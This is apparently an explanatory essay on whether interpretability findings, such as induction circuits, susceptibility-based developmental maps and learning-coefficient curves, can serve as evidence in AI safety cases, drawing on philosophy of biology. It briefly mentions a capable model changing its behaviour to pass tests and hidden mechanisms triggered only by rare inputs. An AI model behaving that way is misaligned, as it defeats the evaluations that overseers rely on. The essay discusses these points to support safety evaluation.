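# Whole-network maps and isolated circuits as evidence for AI safety

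## What a safety case needs, and two ways to look inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers in this field examine a network's weights and internal activity, whereas most testing of AI systems covers only outputs. Many hope that this evidence from inside the model, called white-box evidence, will help show whether a model is safe to use. Some researchers isolate the few parts of a network that produce one behaviour and test those parts by interfering with them. Others map how all the parts they can measure respond to many inputs, and track how the map changes as the network trains. Whether either kind of result is useful evidence of safety depends on what an argument for safety has to establish.

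### The four parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and it has since spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the case before it grants a licence to build or operate.

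Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, applied the idea to the most capable general-purpose models. They divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they sketch one for a language model:

- The objective is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. The sketch draws the line at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more.
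- The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it stays below a set of capability limits that experts have chosen.
- The evidence includes test results, a report from outsiders who attacked the model to find its faults, and a forecast of how much more capable users could make it after release.
- The scope is access over the internet for anyone with a free account, while an AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. It also has an expiry condition: once the model has improved by more than a stated margin, the developer must write a new case.

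Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. But it shows two features of safety cases that matter to anyone who wants to contribute evidence. First, the burden of proof lies with the developer, since reviewers start from the assumption that the system is unsafe. Second, the case has to be about outcomes. A developer who reports having run the best available tests has described a process, and must still explain why the results imply a low risk. Similarly, a discovery about a network's insides may be correct and still support nothing in a safety case until someone connects it to a claim about harm.

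Buhl and colleagues give the usual reason for looking inside a network when behavioural tests are easier to run, which is that a sufficiently capable model might change its behaviour to pass them. Developers may then need evidence from the model's internals or from its training. Safety engineers have a separate reason to care about training. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly consist of arguments, made at release, that nobody has found a problem. They point out that in aerospace, an engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are one check among many. Their complaint fits much of the later work, but it is somewhat unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who advise developers to begin the safety case at the design stage and keep updating it after release.

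### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities using millions or billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts to reduce the loss. The loss for a single token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If *p* is one half, the loss is 0.69, and if *p* is one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The overall loss is the average over a large body of text.

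Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token's position, the network keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. The main parts of a layer are attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and feed-forward blocks, usually called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which transform the information at each position separately. A component is any one of these parts, treated as a unit. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) counts 144 components in Pythia-1B, an openly released model with about a billion weights and sixteen layers, each with eight heads and one MLP.

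A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Pythia-1B comes with 154 checkpoints. A seed is the random starting point of a training run or an analysis, and researchers change it to see whether a result repeats. Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with something uninformative such as its average over many inputs, and measuring how the model's predictions change.

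### The induction circuit

Both research traditions have used one small mechanism as a test case. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found it in toy transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Suppose a text contains "the cat" and later reaches "the" again. A sensible guess for the next word is "cat", and the mechanism lets the network make that guess.

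1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each position to the one after it. The position of the first "cat" now holds a record that "the" came just before.
2. At the second "the", an induction head in the later layer compares the current token with these records. The record that matches is the one stored at "cat".
3. The induction head copies the token it finds at that position, "cat", and so raises the probability of "cat" as the next token.

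The mechanism depends on the offset of one position. If the later head compared tokens directly, it would match "the" with the earlier "the" and copy the wrong word. The mechanism also needs two layers, because the later head uses the earlier one's output. Researchers abbreviate the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A and B can be any tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested the heads on a string of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually go together could not help. The induction heads still attended to the right places.

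Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined 34 transformers throughout training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They studied in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text, which they measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. In small models without MLPs, almost all of this improvement appeared to come from induction heads. The team also changed the architecture so that a head could combine each token with the one before it, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, in-context learning emerged in single-layer models, which otherwise learn very little from context.

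The induction heads formed abruptly, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same period. Some predictions got worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley", the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". A copying mechanism should make this kind of error when a text breaks its own pattern, so the result makes the explanation more convincing. However, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, so the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models rests mainly on correlation.

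### Circuits and developmental maps

The previous-token head and the induction head together form a circuit, a small set of components and connections said to produce one behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers start with a behaviour and look for the parts responsible for it.

A developmental map shows how all the measured components of a network respond to many inputs over the course of training, and the researcher does not have to choose a behaviour beforehand. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) made one for a two-layer transformer with three million weights. They measured the susceptibility of all sixteen attention heads at four checkpoints. Susceptibility relates a component's effect on the overall loss to the loss on one particular token. Earlier studies had already identified the model's induction heads and previous-token heads, so the map could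 be checked against their findings. Repeated phrases such as "the cat … the cat" separated from other text on the map during the same period of training in which, according to those studies, the induction circuit formed.

Ji and colleagues liken the search for circuits to drawing a wiring diagram, and susceptibility and related measurements to surveying the terrain around the trained weights. People work out circuits by hand, for one task and one checkpoint at a time. The survey measurements can be run automatically on every component and every checkpoint, but on their own they cannot show which computation a change in the terrain reflects. Wang and colleagues expect researchers to use the two in sequence, finding an unfamiliar structure with a map and then explaining it with circuit analysis.

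The phrase "developmental map" combines two properties, breadth, which means covering many components at once, and history, which means following how they came to be as they are. A study can have one without the other. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured how the attention heads of Pythia-14M, a much smaller relative of Pythia-1B, responded to 780,000 token sequences, and sorted the responses into 510 clusters. This gives the study great breadth, but it covers only the finished model. Olsson and colleagues followed dozens of models through training but looked for essentially one mechanism, so their study has history with little breadth.

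A broad survey of a network helps analysts check whether they have overlooked something, and anyone who holds the final weights can do one. Tracing the network's development helps establish when and how a mechanism arose, which is the sort of thing Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover, but it requires saved checkpoints that an outside reviewer may never receive. If a developmental map exposes an unwelcome mechanism that a broad survey of the final weights would also have exposed, the history wasn't needed to detect it, though it may help explain the cause.

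### Four questions to ask of internal evidence

**Is a mechanism present?** This is the easiest of the four questions to answer well. For induction heads in small models, researchers gave a step-by-step account, made a correct prediction about random text, and removed the behaviour with ablations. Observation alone would have been weaker evidence, because a network can carry information that an analyst can read out but the network never uses, as Ji and colleagues note of models trained to match brackets. Only an intervention shows that the information affects the output.

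**Is a dangerous mechanism absent?** This is often the most useful thing a safety case could establish. Behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability, but never that it lacks one. For that reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list verifying absence among the tasks that call for mechanistic analysis. But mechanistic analysis may not be able to verify absence either. They also warn that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, since finding one pathway to a behaviour doesn't show how many others there are. Ablation can also make a mechanism seem absent when it isn't. When several heads share a role, removing any one of them may change very little, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the role does not exist. Measuring more of the network should help, but only for the components measured. Gordon and colleagues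 measured only attention heads, and Pythia models also have MLPs.

**Does the finding hold on new inputs?** Analysts usually define a behaviour with a set of example prompts and judge a circuit by how well it accounts for the model's performance on them. A safety case may have to cover a far wider range of inputs. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can type anything. Induction heads did well on random tokens, which are very unlike ordinary text, but that test was possible because their rule is simple enough to predict exactly what it should do on strange inputs. Few behaviours that worry safety researchers follow rules that simple. Without a similar argument for extending it to other inputs, a result from a narrow set of prompts supports only a similarly narrow safety case.

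**Would another analyst reach the same finding?** Developers typically hand a safety case to independent reviewers, who need to be able to check its evidence. Barez and colleagues include stability among their five standards for interpretability research, meaning that a finding should survive a change of random seed, a small change of settings or a rewording of the prompts. The result of an ablation also depends on what the analyst substitutes for the removed output, how they group components, and which measure of the network's output they use. A deeper difficulty is non-identifiability, where several explanations fit the same evidence equally well, so two careful analysts could disagree without either making a mistake.

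Some discrepancies, though, arise because the analysts studied different networks. Wang and colleagues mapped four models that differed in their random starting weights and in the order of their training data. The maps had very similar overall shapes, but the models used different heads for induction. An analyst who retrained a network and found the induction head in a different place would therefore be right about the new network without disproving the original finding. To check a claim about a particular head, a reviewer needs the exact weights that the developer intends to release.

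## Mechanistic and systems explanation in the philosophy of biology

Wang and colleagues mapped four models and found maps of nearly the same shape, although the models used different heads for induction. This could mean that the overall shape is important and it hardly matters which head does what, or that the heads produce the behaviour and the shape is a by-product. Philosophers of biology have argued about this choice for decades, mostly in relation to cells, brains and ecosystems. Mechanists hold that scientists explain something by showing how its organised parts produce it. Their critics reply that an account of the separate parts leaves out the things a living system does because of the pattern of the whole.

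### What makes something a mechanism

Much of the later debate builds on a definition from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of the paper's examples is signaling between two nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities.

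They insist on activities because a list of parts explains very little. Penicillin cures pneumonia through what it does, so naming the drug does not explain the cure. Organisation also matters, because the two cells must lie close together and the steps must happen in the right order and at the right speed.

If a biologist draws a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what that activity is. This is a demanding standard for work on neural networks. An ablation that destroys a behaviour shows that a component matters to it, but not what the component does, so a list of the heads whose removal hurts performance would not meet the standard. The account of the induction circuit meets it fairly well, because researchers can say what each head does and what it passes on.

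The word "regular" in the definition also limits what an explanation covers. Machamer and colleagues mean that a mechanism works in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. A description of a mechanism therefore applies under particular conditions, and anyone relying on it elsewhere has to argue that those conditions still hold.

### Taking a system apart

Researchers have to find a mechanism's parts before they can describe the mechanism. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) examine two strategies biologists use to do this, decomposition, which divides what a system does into smaller tasks, and localisation, which assigns each task to a particular part.

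Such explanations tend to begin crudely and improve. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) illustrates this with the history of research on language. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to a single area at the front of the brain, and many people thought he had found the seat of language in general. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and placed them in different areas. Accounts like his assume that information flows forward from one area to the next, but researchers often go on to find feedback. They then describe an integrated system whose parts constantly influence one another but still have different jobs. In the macaque monkey's visual system, for example, researchers have identified 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible, yet different regions process colour, shape and movement.

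Decomposition and localisation can fail because they assume that nature comes in fairly separate parts arranged in levels, and sometimes it does not, as Bechtel and Richardson acknowledge. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both, so mechanists must either stretch their definition or admit that there are counterexamples.

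Neuropsychologists had long inferred that two skills use separate pathways when they found a double dissociation, in which damage in one patient impairs the first skill but spares the second, and damage in another patient does the reverse. In 1996 David Plaut and colleagues showed that this inference was unreliable by producing double dissociations in a single artificial neural network. Guy van Orden and colleagues took this as support for treating the mind as one undivided system. Bechtel thinks they overreached, because the network could produce the pattern only if different parts of it did different work, even though it had no isolated pathways. His reading seems right, and it also applies to ablation studies. If removing one group of attention heads harms one behaviour and removing another group harms a second, the network has some division of labour, but the two behaviours may still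 share much of the same machinery.

### Showing that a part belongs to a mechanism

Not everything inside a system helps to produce a given behaviour, so scientists need a test of which parts belong. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed one in 2007 called mutual manipulability. A part belongs if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, explain and repair this test using *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. To find out whether a sensory neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism, an experimenter can do three things:

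- suppress the neuron, touch the worm and see whether it still backs away
- stimulate the neuron directly and see whether the worm backs away without a touch
- touch the worm and record whether the neuron fires as it retreats.

Critics, chiefly Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini, found the original version incoherent. They argued that the neuron's firing is part of the worm's retreat, and a whole cannot cause its own parts, any more than speaking a sentence can cause speaking the first half of it. So it makes no sense to intervene on the retreat to see its effect on the neuron. Craver and colleagues answer by redescribing the experiments. The experimenter who touches the worm intervenes on the input to the process, and the backward movement is the output. Together, the three experiments show that the neuron lies causally between that input and output.

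They also require the experiments to match. Suppose that brushing the worm with a hair makes the neuron fire in oscillating bursts, but the experimenter stimulates it with a steady train of 80 spikes a second. The two experiments then test different activities, though both are called "activation". Extreme stimulation can even kill the neuron, which brushing with a hair never does. Ablation in neural networks can have the same problem. If an analyst sets a head's output to zero, and that output is never close to zero in normal use, the network may fail for reasons that have little to do with the head's ordinary role.

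Craver's test is better at including parts than at excluding them. A part that passes in both directions belongs to the mechanism, and in his original account a part that fails in both directions does not. The test doesn't settle whether a part belongs if it passes in only one direction. Attention heads that share a role are an example, since they are active during the behaviour but ablating any one of them may change little.

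A mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger is even harder to identify, because in any experiment without the trigger, changing the mechanism doesn't affect the behavior and changing the behavior doesn't affect the mechanism. Craver and colleagues stress that a part is a component only relative to some activity, so there is a mechanism by which the worm backs away but no mechanism "of the worm". A finding that a part is irrelevant therefore always depends on the activity and conditions the experimenter chose. Developers who claim that a mechanism is absent would like to make that claim without this qualification, but they can't.

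Philosophers still dispute whether the repair succeeds. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that it removes the confusion while keeping the spirit of the original. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, accepts that it removes the incoherence, but argues that it does so by reducing the relation between part and whole to ordinary causal mediation. This reduction may be no loss for a safety reviewer, because a component that carries the effect of an input to a harmful output is worth knowing about however the relation is classified.

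### Explaining by the pattern of the whole

Philippe Huneman, in *Topological explanations and robustness in biological sciences* (2010), argues that some good explanations, which he calls topological, do not describe a mechanism. His main example is the stability of ecosystems. In many food webs, a few species have links to a great many others, while most have only a few links. A random extinction will probably remove a species with few links, so the web usually survives it. This explanation depends on the pattern of links and not on how any particular species hunts or feeds, so it would hold for any other network with the same pattern.

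Systems biologists study how the many parts of a cell or organism behave together, often with mathematical models. Ingo Brigandt, Sara Green and Maureen O'Malley, in *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation* (2018), caution against treating all of this work as a search for mechanisms. Some of it is mechanistic, and mechanistic explanations of complex systems require mathematical models. Systems biologists also look for topological explanations, and for design principles that explain why many systems share a form of organisation without describing any one of them in detail.

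Mechanists reply that networks and dynamics belong inside mechanistic explanation. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen argued this in 2010, using the body's daily clock as their example. In fruit flies, a gene called *period* makes a protein that builds up and shuts the gene down. As the protein breaks down, the gene switches on again. Biologists can't tell just from the parts and what each one does whether this loop will keep cycling or settle to a steady level, so they have to write equations for the loop and solve them. Bechtel and Abrahamsen call the result a dynamic mechanistic explanation, because the equations describe parts that experimenters have already found.

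Bechtel had earlier defended the same view against the philosopher Timothy van Gelder, whose favourite example was James Watt's governor for the steam engine. As the engine speeds up, weighted arms on a spindle swing outwards and gradually close the steam valve; as it slows, they drop and open it again. Van Gelder contrasted this continuous process with a computer program that would measure the speed, compare it with a target and adjust the valve step by step. He thought that only the program divides into parts with separate tasks. Bechtel points out that the governor has such parts too. The arms turn speed into an angle and the valve controls the steam, but these parts don't correspond to the steps a programmer would have listed in advance. An analyst who searches a language model for a part that "decides to deceive" could make the same mistake and find nothing, because the network divides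 the work differently.

The reply works well for clocks and governors. It is less convincing for Huneman's food webs, where details about each species would not better explain why random losses do so little damage. But anyone who wants to explain a neural network by its pattern has to say which pattern. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission that proposes tests without running any, points out that a transformer has many possible graphs. The analyst must choose what counts as a node, what counts as a link, which prompts to use and what to compare the result with.

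Neuroscientists call a network "small-world" if neighbouring nodes form tight clusters but any node can reach any other in a few steps. They measure this with σ = (*C*/*C*₀)/(*L*/*L*₀), where *C* is clustering, *L* is the average path length, and *C*₀ and *L*₀ are the values in comparable random networks. If a researcher compares a transformer with random networks that ignore the order of its layers, a high σ could merely reflect the transformer's architecture. *A Path Already Walked* therefore proposes rejecting the claim that a transformer is small-world if σ is no higher than in networks with the same layer structure, or if σ doesn't help predict behaviour.

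### How a thing works and how it came to be

People often confuse this distinction with a separate one. In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon divided causal explanations into etiological ones, which describe what brought something about, and constitutive ones, which describe its internal workings. For the worm's retreat, Craver and colleagues treat evolution and development as etiological, and the neurons and muscles as constitutive. Each kind of explanation has its own standard of relevance. A mutation that occurred millions of years ago may help explain why worms have the reflex, but it is not a component of the reflex.

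In these terms, the history in a developmental map is etiological. Wang and colleagues borrowed the word "embryology" for such maps. Whether an explanation is etiological doesn't depend on its breadth, since a biologist can trace the evolution of one reflex or describe the current activity of a whole nervous system.

The two kinds of explanation also help with different decisions. If developers know which training data led to an unwanted mechanism, they can change the data for the next model, but they may still not know where to intervene in the model they already have. Identifying the components that carry out the mechanism may allow them to disable or monitor it.

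### Three test cases

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference, and nearly half were essential to all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game when disabled, and a careless analyst might have called one of these a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

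In fact, transistors take part in simple operations, such as adding numbers, that different games use in different ways. The mistake would pass Craver's test, because such a transistor is active when *Donkey Kong* runs and is necessary for it. Machamer and colleagues would also have required a description of the transistor's activity, which the lesion does not provide.

Whole-chip methods did little better. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor at once and reduced the recordings to a few main patterns. Some of these matched real signals, including the clock that synchronizes the chip, but they did not reveal how the chip processes information. Chips differ from trained networks in an important way, because a game is a program stored outside the processor, so a study of the transistors alone could not be expected to find it. The result is still a warning against assuming that complete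 access makes a system easy to understand, since Jonas and Kording could measure and alter every part of the chip.

In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published a wiring diagram of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which they had traced through thousands of electron microscope images. The nervous system has 302 neurons and about 5,000 chemical synapses. The diagram was very useful to researchers, who used it, for instance, to choose which neurons to destroy with a laser when they were working out the touch reflex. But it did not show how strong most connections were, whether they excited or inhibited the next cell, or the chemical signals that travel between neurons with no synapse joining them.

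In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light, one at a time, and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted. Some neurons affected others without any direct wired connection. The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

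This case supports measuring responses broadly over recording structure broadly. But its warning for AI is weaker than it first appears, because an artificial network's weights already include the strength and sign of every connection, and no chemicals leak between its components. Developers have a far better wiring diagram than worm biologists ever did, but they have difficulty making sense of it.

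Lobsters and crabs have a small group of neurons that produces a steady three-part rhythm and moves food through the stomach. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked how precisely this circuit's settings had to be tuned. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, varying the properties of the cells and the strengths of the synapses, and compared the output with recordings from lobsters. About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a realistic rhythm. Some of these had almost indistinguishable rhythms despite very different settings.

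An observer could not work out a circuit's settings from its rhythm alone. Two systems that behave alike in behavioural tests may therefore differ in what would disrupt them. In later experiments from Marder's laboratory, crab circuits with similar rhythms at ordinary temperatures broke down in different ways when heated. The finding also limits how far a detailed explanation of one individual applies to another.

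However, every version of the model had the same three cells with the same connections, so a description of that layout would have held for all of them. The result also differs from non-identifiability, where several circuits in a single language model may each seem to account for the same behaviour. Each simulated circuit had definite settings that anyone with access could have read off.

### Does safety require understanding the whole system?

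Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply this philosophical literature to AI safety. They criticise what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy in explainable AI research, in which researchers build many separate tools that each answer a narrow question, such as which features of an input most influenced a decision. Kästner and Crook argue that these answers, however useful, don't explain how the system works as a whole. Safety requires such an explanation because nobody can test every input, and only generalisable knowledge of how the components work together lets people anticipate what the system will do in new situations.

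Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP would classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this. A tool that highlighted the label as the influential part of the image would not have explained why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and predict. CLIP was not in use anywhere dangerous, but Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar flaw in an airport weapons scanner.

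The apple example shows that internal evidence can reveal a weakness that testers missed. It is weaker evidence that safety requires understanding the whole system, because the researchers predicted one kind of error by understanding one kind of neuron, without a complete account of CLIP. A complete account would be valuable for ruling out every other hidden weakness, but the example cannot show that anyone is able to do that.

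Kästner and Crook expect researchers to understand whole networks by mechanistic methods. They want researchers to decompose a network, localise functions in its parts and then put it back together, and they say explicitly that "holistic" need not be opposed to reductionist methods. Their example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The group traced a curve-detecting circuit through five layers and about 50,000 weights. They checked that the neurons responded to curves of any colour or fill, not just to certain curved objects. Finally, one of them followed their explanation to set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, and it responded much as the original did. Few interpretability findings have passed such a severe test. Still, the circuit covers only the early stages of one network, so it supports the hope of understanding a whole network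 but does not come close to fulfilling it.

Pairing developmental maps with systems explanation and circuits with mechanistic explanation is therefore only roughly right. Kästner and Crook want an account of the whole and would build it from circuits. Olah's group also borrowed the idea of a network motif, a small pattern of connections that recurs many times, from systems biology. And a map can help an entirely mechanistic project by showing analysts where to look.

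Kästner and Crook answer several objections, some more successfully than others. One objection is that networks may not divide into parts. They reply that this is a matter of degree, and that only serious attempts will show how far a given network can be taken apart. Another is that nobody understands brains either. They reply that researchers have complete access to a network and can run any experiment on it, but the microprocessor study is a reason to be less optimistic about how much this helps.

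They also expect insights to transfer between models, partly because systems that perform the same hard tasks efficiently should end up organised alike. Analysts would then not have to start again with every release. The crustacean results suggest that the general organisation might transfer while the details do not, so a safety case that depended on the details would need fresh analysis for each release.

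### What counts as a mechanistic explanation of a network

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that interpretability researchers are looking for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense, but object to the common assumption that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and no single level is the real one. Someone studying a reflex can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while someone studying ion channels treats it as a complicated mechanism.

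Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features, produce finer or coarser features depending on their settings. Many researchers treat this as a failure to find the true features. Williams and colleagues suggest that several divisions may be legitimate, and that researchers should judge each by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for their purpose.

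They also reject the usual contrast between mechanistic and behavioural research. A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, which people usually discover by watching behaviour. Careful study of odd cases and breakdowns can then narrow down the plausible mechanisms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are stricter. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it concerns the network itself rather than a larger product built around it, refers to real things inside the network, gives a continuous causal chain from input to output, and makes predictions that could turn out false.

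They then separate two meanings of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, which is close to what circuit researchers usually measure. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's internal activity, layer by layer, on a stated range of data. This difference matters to a reviewer worried about new inputs, because an explanation that matches only the outputs gives little reason to expect that it will still match them on those inputs.

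Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each network contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, which seems to conflict with the pluralism of Williams and colleagues. The conflict is smaller in practice because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a human depends on what the person already knows and wants to do, and that a guarantee about a critical system needs more precision than a rough attempt to steer one. Under pluralism, two analysts can describe a network at different levels and both be right, but if they predict different results from the same intervention, at least one is wrong.

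In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare several methods by these standards. They find that clustering a network's inputs or internal activity produces testable claims but is not causal-mechanistic, since it does not describe the steps between input and output. The same would be true of a map that showed only that certain tokens belong together. Circuits do well on causal detail and testability but badly on unification, because researchers mostly study them one at a time and have few general principles about which circuits a network will contain or how they fit together.

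Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare endlessly cataloguing features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. They hope that several fields, including research on how networks develop, will supply general laws. If research on development does so, it may contribute to circuit research mainly by helping analysts predict which kinds of mechanism to expect, and when.

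Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to concern the model alone, which limits what such explanations can contribute to a safety case. People use systems that combine the model with search tools, repeated sampling, monitors or other models. A reviewer could not use even a completely faithful explanation of the main model to determine whether the misuse monitor in Buhl and colleagues' sketch works.

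## Mapping a whole network as it trains

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that research on how networks develop will give interpretability some general laws. Much of this research comes from Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, whose maps of networks are based on a measurement called susceptibility. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measurement and took its name from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field. In a neural network, susceptibility connects one component to one token in its context. It shows whether small changes to the component that harm the network overall also make that token harder to predict.

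### How susceptibility works

To measure susceptibility, researchers start from a trained network, choose a component such as an attention head, and make many small random changes to its weights while holding all the other weights fixed. For each change they record two numbers:

- the component loss, φ, which is how far the network's overall loss rises above its trained level
- the token's excess loss, ℓ − L, which is the loss on the chosen token minus the overall loss.

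The susceptibility, χ, is minus the covariance of these numbers:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The covariance is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to rise together. Suppose there are only three possible changes to a head's weights, all equally likely:

| Weight change | Component loss | Token's excess loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
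| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 3.33 |

The covariance is 3.33 − (1 × 2) = 1.33, so the susceptibility is −1.33. The changes that most harm the network's predictions overall harm its prediction of this token even more, as one would expect if the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". If the token's signs are reversed, so that its excess losses are 0, −2 and −4, the susceptibility becomes +1.33. Damaging the head now makes this token easier to predict compared with others, which suggests that the head was lowering its probability. They call this "suppression". A head may suppress a token because it favours a different continuation.

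A sampling algorithm chooses the changes by taking small, noisy steps away from the trained weights. It favours weights with a low loss, and a penalty pulls it back towards the starting point, so severe damage is rare in the sample. Baker and colleagues regard the quality of this sampling as the main limitation of their method. They subtract each head's average susceptibility before analysing the numbers, so a negative value means the head supports this token more than it supports a typical one.

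Ablation removes a head's output completely, whereas susceptibility concerns weights close to the ones the network really has. This avoids the problem Craver and colleagues raised about stimulating a worm's neuron in a way that never happens in nature. But susceptibility is not a gentler version of ablation. When Baker and colleagues compared them, a token's susceptibility had very little correlation with the change in its loss after ablation. They reasonably take this as a sign that susceptibility captures something new, but it also means that removing a head with a large susceptibility may have little effect.

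Susceptibility is also the rate at which a component's average loss changes as a token in its context becomes more common in the training data, apart from a constant factor. Researchers can therefore use it to plan changes to that data. Suppose the token in the table, together with its context, became slightly more common. Weights that predict it badly would become less likely. Those weights also raise the overall loss, so the average component loss would fall.

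The equivalence is exact only for extremely small changes in the data and an idealised learner that chooses weights at random, with probabilities that depend on their loss. Real networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) acknowledge that the match between the idealised learner and gradient descent is a hypothesis with some support but no proof.

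### The local learning coefficient

The average component loss is also closely related to the local learning coefficient, a measure of how tightly the training data pin down a network's weights near their trained values. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is within some small tolerance of the trained loss, and measure the volume they occupy. Then halve the tolerance and measure again. The local learning coefficient, λ, is the number of times the volume halves, in the limit of a very small tolerance ε:

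λ = −log₂(volume at ε/2 ÷ volume at ε)

A network with a single weight *w*, trained to zero, is a simple example. If the loss is *w*², a tolerance of ε allows any value between −√ε and √ε. Halving the tolerance divides this range by √2, and two such divisions halve it, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, it is flatter near zero, so halving the tolerance divides the range by only the fourth root of 2, and λ is 1/4. If the loss does not depend on *w* at all, the range doesn't shrink and λ is zero.

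In a simple statistical model where the data determine every parameter, each parameter contributes 1/2 to λ. Neural networks usually have a much lower total, because many combinations of weights can change with little effect on the loss. Researchers estimate λ by averaging the rise in loss over the sampled weights and multiplying by a constant. For one component, this average is the average of φ, so susceptibility indicates how the component's local learning coefficient would change if the training data changed.

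Jesse Hoogland and colleagues had tracked the local learning coefficient of the whole three-million-weight transformer that Wang and colleagues later mapped. They divided its training into five stages at the turning points of the coefficient's curve. The network first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. Previous-token heads began to form in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. Hoogland and colleagues could not determine what mainly changed in the fifth stage, which takes up nearly two-thirds of the training run.

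Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have so far matched such turning points to known events only after training, and nobody has shown that they can predict a transition before it occurs. A developer could still use the curve to choose which checkpoints to examine, but it would be a mistake to rely on it for early warning.

### From susceptibilities to a map

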